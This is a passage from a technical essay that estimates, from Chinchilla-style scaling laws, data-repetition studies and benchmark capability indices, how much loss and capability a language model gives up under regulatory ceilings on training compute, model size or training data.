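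where η is half of α, and a′ and b′ are fitted constants. If N is fixed, then M = C/(6N²), and M^η × C^−η no longer depends on C. The first part of the reducible loss then stops falling, and what remains is exactly the size floor.

### A ceiling on compute

When compute is limited but model size is not, the developer should use the compute-optimal split, which at 10²⁴ FLOP is 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. The reducible loss is then 0.143 nats, about three times the frontier's 0.047, because 500^0.178 is 3.03. The total loss is 1.960, which is 0.095 above the frontier's. E cancels in this gap, so an error in E alone would not change it.

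A gap of 0.095 nats means that the limited model's perplexity is e^0.095, or 1.10, times the frontier model's (7.10 compared with 6.45). On average, the limited model gives the right token about 9% less probability than the frontier model. This percentage does not measure the difference in useful ability, which is harder to determine.

Uncertainty about the true frontier has a limited effect on the gap. The gap is 0.089 if the frontier is at 250 times the ceiling instead of 500, and 0.107 if it is at 2,500 times. If E is right and the rival predicts the same text with the same methods, even unlimited compute and data would only lower its loss to 1.817. Growth at the frontier therefore can't widen the gap beyond 0.143 nats, or 15% in perplexity, which is about one and a half times the loss already given up.

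A much lower ceiling of 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, would widen the gap to the frontier to 0.277 nats, or 32% in perplexity.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats) | Gap to frontier | Extra perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 1.864 | – | – |
| Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.095 | 10% |
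| Limit of 10 billion parameters, unlimited data | 10 billion | Unlimited | 1.978 | 0.113 | 12% |
| Limit of 10 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 10 billion | 15 trillion | 2.009 | 0.145 | 16% |
| Both limits | 10 billion | 17 trillion | 2.008 | 0.144 | 15% |

The size limit raises the loss more than the compute limit does. Even with unlimited training text and compute, a 10-billion-parameter model would have a higher loss than the compute-limited model.

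### A ceiling on data

The floor for a limit on data has the same form. With an unlimited number of parameters and one pass over D tokens, the loss approaches

E + B/D^β

By the same steps, the data-limited model can at best match a compute-optimal model that saw (1 + β/α)^(1/β), or about 7.1, times as much data. With a limit of 1 trillion tokens, the loss cannot fall below 1.902. The compute-optimal model for that much text has 54 billion parameters and a loss of 1.992, so making the model larger could in principle lower the loss by about 0.09 nats.

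I wouldn't put much weight on this floor, because it describes an infinitely large model trained on each text only once, and nobody would train that way with so little data. If the limit is on distinct tokens, a developer can go over the text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new, so it needs a correction for repeated ones.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, made the first widely used correction, from more than 400 runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four epochs are almost as good as the same number of fresh tokens. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went over 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They then replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

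D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ levels off at 16 × U, so repeating a text can never help more than having 16 times as much distinct text. With 1 trillion distinct tokens, the data term falls from 0.085 after one epoch to 0.053 after four and 0.036 after sixteen, and further repetition cannot bring it below 0.031.

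Too much repetition also makes a model worse. The model starts to overfit, learning the details of its training text instead of patterns that carry over to new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs, but their formula can't represent it because D′ never falls as R rises.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Chinchilla law as it is, counts repeated tokens in full, and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, N is the size of the model, and U is the amount of distinct text. With this one extra constant, the law predicted losses much better than the effective-data formula did, even on Muennighoff's own published runs.

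The two corrections lead to different advice on how to spend extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Muennighoff's team using Chinchilla constants that came from someone else's runs and fitted the team's own runs badly. They also tested both recommendations with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The effective-data formula led to a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.34. The penalty formula led to a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs, which reached 17.73.

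If Lovelace and colleagues are right, a limit on data alone could inadvertently encourage developers to build larger models, which have the most room for a learned optimizer.

Later measurements show how strongly the cost of repetition depends on size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on between 1 and 16 epochs of web text, and compared each with a model of the same size that saw only fresh text. The extra loss from repetition closely followed a single quantity:

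z = (R − 1) × N/U

In their notation, R counts all epochs, including the first, and N includes every parameter. The extra loss was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones at about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, so over-trained models tolerate more repetition. This was four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

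A small model therefore loses little by repeating its data. Suppose a 10-billion-parameter model trains on 1 trillion distinct tokens about 17 times over, instead of on 17 trillion different tokens. Then z is about 0.16, and the extra loss is 0.003 bits per byte, or about 0.008 nats per token at four bytes per token. The effective-data formula gives 0.005. Both estimates are small, though they are extrapolations, since no model in Chai and Xiong's main experiment had more than 300 tokens per parameter.

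The same limit would be a serious problem for the frontier run. Training its 2.3-trillion-parameter model would take 36 epochs, and z would be about 81. At the highest values of z, many of Chai and Xiong's models ended up with a higher loss than they would have had after a single epoch. A developer could avoid that by training a smaller model or stopping earlier, but couldn't use all 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP productively with this recipe. A limit on distinct data that applied to everyone would therefore narrow the gap between small and large models.

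The timing of repeats also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong showed their models each portion of the data several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same number of repeats over the run. The benefit of repeating text also shrank faster when the text was more predictable.

### Heavier regularization

The results so far come mostly from standard training settings, and a developer short of data can do better than these settings allow. One method is weight decay, which pulls all the parameters slightly towards zero at each step and so makes it harder for a model to memorize its training text.

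Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the standard weight decay, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the standard value. When weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs were all tuned, the loss kept falling as the models grew, even at 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters per token.

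They estimated the lowest loss each method could reach:

- 3.75 nats with the standard settings
- 3.43 with tuned weight decay and an unlimited number of parameters
- 3.17 with an unlimited number of such models, each unlimited in size, whose predictions are averaged (an ensemble)

Matching the second loss with the standard settings would take 2.29 times as much data, and matching the third would take 5.17 times as much. Both losses are extrapolations to infinite size, but the models that Kim and colleagues trained came reasonably close. With the standard settings, it would take 2.09 times as much data to match their best single model and 3.75 times as much to match their ensemble of five.

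Under the refitted formula, 2.29 times as much data would lower the data term by 26%, and 5.17 times as much would lower it by 45%. It's uncertain whether such gains hold at trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the advantage persists. However, 1.6 billion tokens is only about a thousandth of the text used for a large model.

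Lovelace and colleagues confirm that weight decay reduces overfitting. Raising it to ten times the standard value cut their overfitting constant P by about 70%, but also raised the loss of models that saw each token only once. The stronger setting therefore helps only when data is short relative to compute. With 250 million distinct tokens, the two settings performed equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the stronger setting lowered perplexity from 23.13 to 20.34.

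Another method is to hide random parts of the input during training while still having the model predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct data. They also argue that the Chinchilla law has the wrong form for repeated data, because it treats size and data as separate terms when the two interact. Their alternative formula includes this interaction and fits runs with repeated data substantially better. This is another reason not to trust the simple data floor.

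These methods do much less for a model under a size ceiling. An ensemble of five 10-billion-parameter models would count as 50 billion parameters. Stronger regularization helps a model that is large for its data, but a 10-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens is small for its data.

### Which ceiling binds

A ceiling binds if removing it would lower the loss. Comparing the permitted size and data with the compute-optimal N and D for the permitted compute shows which ceiling binds. If both are at least as large as those optimal values, only the compute ceiling binds, and the loss is L(C).

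If the permitted size is smaller than the compute-optimal size, the size ceiling binds. The developer should then build the largest permitted model and use all the compute to train it on D = C/(6N) tokens, where N is the permitted size. If D exceeds the data ceiling, the developer can repeat the permitted text until further epochs stop helping. Any compute left after that can't improve the model, so the compute ceiling no longer binds.

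If the permitted data is smaller than the compute-optimal D but the permitted model size is at least the compute-optimal size, data is the binding constraint. The developer should build a larger model and repeat the text a few times, with stronger weight decay.

The point at which a size ceiling starts to bind is

C = 6 × (N/G)^(1/a)

A 10-billion-parameter model is compute-optimal at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, with about 200 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues got nearly the same figures, 1.23 × 10²² FLOP and 205 billion tokens, by a method that doesn't use the formula. Below this amount of compute, a limit of 10 billion parameters doesn't raise the loss. Above about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 42 times as much, a compute-optimal run has a lower loss than a 10-billion-parameter model can reach, however long the developer trains it. The size limit therefore gives up more performance than a compute limit in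 that range.

A compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well past that point. The compute-optimal model for that budget has 96 billion parameters, almost ten times the size limit, so a developer subject to both limits is constrained mainly by size. Removing the size limit would lower the loss from 2.008 to 1.960. Removing the compute limit instead could lower it no further than 1.978, and reaching that figure would require unlimited text.

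## How far the calculated loss can be trusted

Every loss calculated so far depends on the five constants that Epoch AI fitted to the Chinchilla training runs. Other reasonable ways of fitting those runs give different constants, which change some of the conclusions.

### What went wrong in the original fit

Hoffmann and colleagues used an optimizer to find the constants that minimized the mismatch between the formula and the measured losses, but it stopped too soon. Besiroglu and colleagues explain that the team had averaged the mismatch over all its runs instead of adding it up, which made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller and so ended the search early. The original team has confirmed the mistake.

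Rounding made the published formula less accurate. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gives 0.2849. Because D is raised to this power, the rounding increases the data term by about 13% for a run on 100 billion tokens. Using the more precise value removes most of the misfit, but the refitted constants still match the data clearly better. The original constants also implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the team's other two methods both gave roughly 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

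The early stop also explains some implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The team put the exponent a, which sets how fast the compute-optimal size grows with compute, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval for a is about 0.05 wide. They calculate that an interval as narrow as the team's would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

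They had to read each loss from the colour of a point on a chart, which is accurate only to about 0.01 nats, so the wide interval could have come from reading errors. In June 2026, Sun and Xiao avoided this problem in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* by decoding 115 runs from a chart that shows loss as a position, using the exact coordinates stored in the file. Their interval for a was still 0.045 wide, around a central estimate of 0.50. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the solution already fitted.

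Neither group trained new models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues did so for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), and their best-tuned runs gave an exponent of 0.497. At Chinchilla's compute, this implies an optimal size of 77 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

Their other results show how easily extrapolation magnifies the effects of small choices. The largest runs used about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's compute. With settings like those of Kaplan's team, the same method put the optimal size at 3 trillion parameters. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered it to 787 billion, and shortening the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 292 billion. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which was Hoffmann's explanation for the disagreement with Kaplan, only lowered it to 183 billion.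 Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size gave the final 77 billion, even with a constant learning rate after warm-up.

### What the choice of fit does to the answer

With its unrounded constants, the original Chinchilla law is

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

With the original constants, the loss floor for a 10-billion-parameter model is 1.858 nats. A compute-optimal run that matches it has 101 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens, and takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the refit constants, the compute-optimal run that matches the model's floor takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The original constants therefore make the same size limit look about eight times less severe, measured in compute.

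This also overturns the claim that no dense 10-billion-parameter model could predict better than Chinchilla with the methods of 2022. Under the original constants, a model of that size would match Chinchilla after training on about 25 trillion tokens.

The original fit is known to be worse, so it serves here as a stress test. Sound fits also differ. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) refitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs using several measures of mismatch. Squared error gave an E of 1.905, while a Huber loss, which puts less weight on outliers, gave 1.827. The gaps below are calculated from these constants and assume a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

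| Fit | Compute matching the 10-billion-parameter floor (FLOP) | Gap with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (nats) | Gap with 10 billion parameters, unlimited data (nats) | Gap with 10 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.1 × 10²³ | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.141 |
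| Czech and colleagues, Huber loss | 1.8 × 10²³ | 0.093 | 0.143 | 0.163 |

The equivalent compute varies nearly 40-fold across the four fits, or about fourfold without the original fit. The gaps in nats vary much less. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the largest gap is 16% above the smallest.

In all four fits, that model gives up more than a model limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. With unlimited data, the order depends on the fit, because under the original constants the size limit reduces performance less than the compute limit. The largest possible gap between the compute-limited model and frontier models, however much they grow, was previously calculated as 0.143 nats and now ranges from 0.10 to 0.21 nats across the fits.

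### Fits that match the data equally well

Even with better optimization, very different constants can match the same runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured the effect of this on four published sets of training runs: Chinchilla's, Meta's for Llama 3, one from Apple and the open Delphi suite. They fitted each set by the standard procedure, then looked for the constants that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the set's largest training compute while matching the data at least as well. The two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

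Some of this spread comes from imperfect fitting. The standard procedure left a mismatch 2% to 180% above the smallest possible, and a better fit would rule out some of the alternatives. But the search for extremes wasn't exhaustive, so the range at the same level of mismatch could be wider. Mlodozeniec and Frei also built a synthetic example with ten data points, designed to be ambiguous. Two fits provably within 1% of the smallest possible mismatch still implied a 75-fold difference in compute.

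At the refitted formula's rate of improvement, a 146-fold difference in compute corresponds to only a 2.4-fold difference in reducible loss, and a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to a 1.6-fold difference. These are still large uncertainties, and the calculations for a ceiling extrapolate much further than 300-fold. The largest Chinchilla run in Mlodozeniec and Frei's set took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 300 times that is 9 × 10²³, just short of the compute ceiling. The assumed frontier run is about 170,000 times as large as that Chinchilla run.

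The ambiguity arises because a formula with a low E and slowly shrinking terms can give almost the same losses over a limited range as one with a high E and quickly shrinking terms. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the Chinchilla runs, the four fits in the table give losses between 2.525 and 2.531 nats. For the frontier run, their losses range from 1.77 to 1.94 nats. More runs of the same size as Chinchilla's would do little to distinguish between the fits.

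Because the curve is flat at high compute, small errors in loss become large errors in compute. The frontier's reducible loss is only 0.047 nats under the refit. If E were 0.01 nats higher and the other constants stayed the same, reaching the frontier's loss would take nearly four times as much compute. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E.

The smallest models also strongly affect E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tests the effect of adding the same error to every model's parameter count. Changing that error from about −40 million to +40 million raised E from 1.565 to 1.897 and α from 0.199 to 0.481. An error of 40 million is only about 0.25% of the largest Chinchilla model's parameter count but nearly as large as that of the smallest, which had 44 million parameters (not the often-quoted 70 million).

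The advice on how to split compute is more reliable than the predicted loss. The same paper reports that the Chinchilla parameter counts are ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but finds that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't change meaningfully with the choice of count. Moderate errors in the split also waste little compute. Czech and colleagues estimate that a common curve-fitting shortcut, applied to Meta's Llama 3 data, overstates the best number of tokens by about 60% at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training on that many tokens would waste only 6.5% of the compute.

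### Other limits on extrapolation

The largest Chinchilla models had about 16 billion parameters, so a 10-billion-parameter model is within the tested range for size, but 15 trillion tokens is 30 times as many as the longest run used. The compute-optimal model for 10²⁴ FLOP is six times as large as any model in the data. The frontier model is more than 140 times as large as any of them and uses 72 times as much text as the longest run, so its loss is the least certain number in the comparison.

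The constants also come from one dataset, one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and one family of architectures. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Other kinds of data can change the constants much more. The ratio of β to α is 1.05 in the refit for text, but Czech and colleagues report 1.56 for a model of mixed audio and text and 1.91 for a multimodal mixture-of-experts model. A model that predicts camera frames would need its own constants.

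Changing the tokenizer changes the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good. If tokens cover an average of five bytes of text instead of four, the loss per token is 25% higher. Comparisons between models with different tokenizers should therefore use loss per byte.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a different formula, because the Chinchilla law uses a single parameter count, N. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, would have a size term of 0.204 nats if N meant its 5 billion active parameters and 0.068 if it meant all 117 billion. The right figure presumably lies somewhere between, but the difference between the two is larger than the entire gap calculated for the compute ceiling. Researchers have published versions of the law with extra terms for the share of experts in use, which are better suited to comparing a dense predictor with a mixture-of-experts rival.

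The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at mathematics or programming without lowering its loss on ordinary text. If the rival has had a lot of reinforcement learning and the limited predictor has had none, the gap in nats understates the rival's advantage.

### Reporting a range

Given all this, a single figure for the performance given up is misleading. A developer or regulator could calculate a range as follows:

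1. Collect several sets of constants fitted to the same text with the same tokenizer. A systematic search for near-best fits, like Mlodozeniec and Frei's, is the best source, and the four fits in the table are a cheap substitute.
2. Test each set on real runs larger than any used in the fitting, and drop those that miss badly. The Delphi suite includes seven such runs, the largest at 10²³ FLOP.
3. Calculate the limited model's loss and the rival's loss from the same constants, then subtract. Mixing fits would count a disagreement about E as lost performance. For example, subtracting the rival's 1.772 under the original constants from the limited model's 1.960 under the refit gives a gap of 0.19 nats, when no single fit in the table gives more than 0.13.
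4. Repeat the calculation for each plausible size of the frontier.
5. Report the lowest and highest gaps alongside a central one, and note which conclusions hold in every case. Equivalent compute deserves no more than an order of magnitude.

Without the second step, the four fits and a frontier at 250 to 2,500 times the compute ceiling give these ranges:

| Limit | Central gap (nats) | Range (nats) | Extra perplexity |
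|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.095 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 7% to 16% |
| 10 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.145 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 15% to 19% |

The range for the size limit is probably too narrow. Four fits are a small sample of those that would match the data, and all four are based on the same Chinchilla runs, so anything peculiar to the text and methods used in those runs affects all of them.

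## Turning lost prediction into lost capability

A model limited to 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute should have a loss about 0.095 nats above the frontier model's, but it is hard to tell from this figure what the limited model could do, because the same average can come from very different gaps on individual tokens. If the limited model did slightly worse on every token, few users would notice. But the two models might do equally well on 49 tokens out of 50 and differ by 4.75 nats on the fiftieth. The limited model would then give the right token less than a hundredth of the probability that the frontier model gives it. If such tokens hold the results of calculations or the key steps of arguments, the limited model would fail at tasks the frontier model does reliably.

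Even small differences in loss can matter, since the refitted formula puts Gopher only 0.026 nats behind the clearly stronger Chinchilla.

### Fitting task error to loss

The most direct translation is to measure both loss and test scores for many models and fit a curve between them. Gadre and colleagues did this with their set of 104 models. They chose 17 standard tests on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance, and fitted the average share of wrong answers to the loss on a set of web text:

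Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a predictor with no skill, and k and γ are fitted constants. The curve gets steeper as loss falls, so a 0.1-nat gap between two strong models corresponds to a larger difference in correct answers than the same gap between two weak ones. A limit on size, data or compute gives up loss at the strong end, where each 0.1 nats has this larger effect.

Combined with a scaling law, this curve predicts test error from model size and the amount of training data alone. The team fitted both to small runs and predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which took 20 times as much compute as those runs. The prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true error, depending on the training dataset. For a heavily over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, it was off by 3.6%.

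Scores on individual tests were much harder to predict than the average. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, the predictions missed by 26% to 82%. The average was predictable only because the fit included one fairly large model. When the team left out that 1.4-billion-parameter run, the prediction error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

The formula can be rearranged to price a gap in loss. If the limited model's loss is higher by ΔL, then

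ε − Err(limited) = (ε − Err(rival)) × e^(−γΔL)

so the limited model keeps a fraction e^(−γΔL) of the rival's lead over a hopeless predictor. With a gap of 0.095 nats, it keeps 91% if γ is 1 and 62% if γ is 5. The same gap can therefore be cheap on one test and expensive on another, and a developer would have to measure γ for the tasks that matter.

The constants from these experiments aren't suitable for use at the ceiling. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the ceiling, and the 17 tests are easy by current standards. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, models of this kind still scored close to chance. Gadre and colleagues also tested models straight after pretraining, whereas developers usually release them after post-training.

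### From training compute to attainable scores

Another approach predicts test scores directly from compute, without using loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute spent on pretraining. They use more than 2,000 new results and about 5,000 existing ones, most of them from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

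For each test they fit an S-shaped curve near the top of the scores:

attainable score = s₀ + S × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The score starts at s₀, rises with compute and levels off at s₀ + S. The curve is meant to have 98% of the models at each level of compute below it. To get this, the fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it.

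Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the single best score. The best score rises with the number of attempts, even if methods don't improve. A top score can also be suspicious. For example, one model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base got 8%.

Their estimates for a pretraining budget of 10²⁴ FLOP give a rough idea of how much capability is lost to the compute ceiling. No rival can score more than 100%, so the last column gives the largest loss the ceiling could cause on each test.

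| Test | What it covers | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest possible cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 82.8% | 17.2 |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult questions from many academic subjects | 56.3% | 43.7 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from mathematics competitions | 53.9% | 46.1 |
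| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 53.5% | 46.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | 57.6 |

These scores slightly overstate what a developer under the ceiling could achieve, because only the base model's pretraining compute is counted, while the ceiling also covers post-training.

To see whether such estimates last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is only limited support for the curves, because a flat line that ignored compute did not do much worse. Averaged over all six tests, the flat line missed the target by 3.6 points on later models, compared with 2.2 for the curves. Better evidence comes from 2,400 models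 that weren't on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best of these models' scores on every test except MATH Level 5, where several models scored clearly above the curve.

The exception probably arises because mathematics scores depend heavily on post-training. Before post-training, models already score close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro, so better post-training can raise their scores only a little, but they score far below the limit on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. As developers got better at post-training, the attainable mathematics score rose without any increase in pretraining compute.

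This makes the 53.9% for MATH Level 5 look out of date. When Zhang and colleagues fitted scores to model size and release date, with the newer models included, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model of that size on almost 13 trillion tokens. However, some of the strongest small models may have used more compute, and the newer models raised the MATH boundary mainly at high compute. The ceiling probably lowers the attainable score on this test by well under 46 points, but it's unclear how far under.

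On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52%. Some of that rise may have come from developers training small models on much more text. That would be consistent with a stable relationship between compute and score.

In the same fit, each unit increase in the logarithm of a model's size raised the log-odds of a right answer in the latest period by 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. If the logarithm is natural, increasing a model from 13 billion to 130 billion parameters would raise its score from 94% to 99% on MATH Level 5, and from 52% to 76% on MMLU-Pro. A limit on size therefore seems to lower scores much more on tests of knowledge than on competition mathematics, though part of the difference arises because a model that already scores 94% can gain few points, however much more capable it becomes.

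### A combined capability index

A scale that covers many tests at once avoids this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind by giving every model a capability K and every test a difficulty d and a slope s. The model's predicted score on the test is

score = σ(s × (K − d))

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability, close to 0% on a much harder test, and close to 100% on a much easier one. Ho and colleagues fitted the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models that never took the same test can be compared because other models took both of their tests. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

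The fit doesn't use training compute, so the team could check afterwards how capability varies with it. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

K = k × ln C + constant

Ho and colleagues measured the slope k in three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore raises capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units.

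Epoch AI publishes a version of this index with a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The paper gives the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale is about 24 points, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points. If the October 2024 release were the one set at 130, the same increase would add 11. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists OpenAI's o3 at 146.8, about 3 points below GPT-5.

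The frontier run used 500 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, which corresponds to 1.04 units of capability at the average slope. The ceiling therefore lowers capability by about the difference between GPT-4, which had a capability of 1.60 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-5. That loss is far larger than a 10% rise in perplexity makes it seem.

Ho and colleagues also related their scale to the 50% time horizons that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures mostly on software tasks. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and each additional unit corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long (e^3.69). At that rate, a model at the ceiling would have a horizon about 1/47 as long as the frontier model's. The ratio is about 1/31 under the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the index, that 5 points roughly double the horizon.

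| Source of the slope | k | Value of 10 times the compute (units) | Cost of the ceiling (units) | Cost of the ceiling (points) | Frontier horizon ÷ limited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 18 | 16 |
| Average of the Llama families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 1.04 | 25 | 47 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 30 | 98 |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 33 | 155 |

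The last row probably overstates the lost capability. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, so a slope fitted to all of them includes some of the gains from better methods. The other rows are based on only four models per family, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no reason to exclude it. Uncertainty about the frontier matters less. At the average slope, the lost capability is 0.93 units if the frontier is 250 times the ceiling and 1.31 if it is 2,500 times.

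If two models with the same loss have the same capability, the method can also estimate the capability lost by limiting a model to 10 billion parameters. After training on 15 trillion tokens, such a model has an equivalent compute about 2,650 times smaller than the frontier's, which corresponds to 1.3 units of lost capability. It is quite possible that the equivalent compute is wrong by a factor of ten, which would change this estimate by 0.39 units.

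A single capability index can't describe everything a model does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A limited model designed for one purpose could similarly do much better at that purpose than the index predicts.

### Sudden jumps in task scores

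The index changes smoothly with compute, but scores on a single task sometimes stay near zero through several increases in scale and then jump. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities that appear this way emergent. If such abilities are common, a limit might fall just below a jump and keep a model from gaining the ability at all, which nobody could have predicted from the gradual fall in loss.

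Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the way people score the tasks. Gadre and colleagues repeat their simplest example, in which a model has to produce a sequence of ℓ tokens exactly. Its chance of failing is roughly

1 − (perplexity)^(−ℓ)

which is the earlier formula for test error with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Suppose the right answer is 30 tokens long and the model is equally likely to get each token right:

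| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 74% |

A test that gave credit for each token would show steady improvement from 80% to 99%, while one that gave credit only for a perfect answer would show almost no improvement until late, then a steep rise.

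This reply convincingly explains how a jump can happen without any sudden change inside the model. It doesn't prove that every jump happens this way, since a model could also acquire a new method. The cause of a jump affects how much warning someone deciding on a ceiling will have. When the scoring causes the jump, a developer can see it coming by measuring how much probability smaller models assign to the right answer, even while those models still score zero.

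The loss of ability is real in both cases. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because a program with one wrong line may not run. If the average gap of 0.095 nats applied to each token of an answer, a model at the ceiling would produce a correct ten-token answer 39% as often as the frontier model, and a correct fifty-token answer less than 1% as often.

### Compounding over long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to work done in many steps, such as a research project or a long programming task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable on each step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 90% of the time, even though their scores on a test of single steps would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

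Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen probability of success s:

H = ln s / ln p

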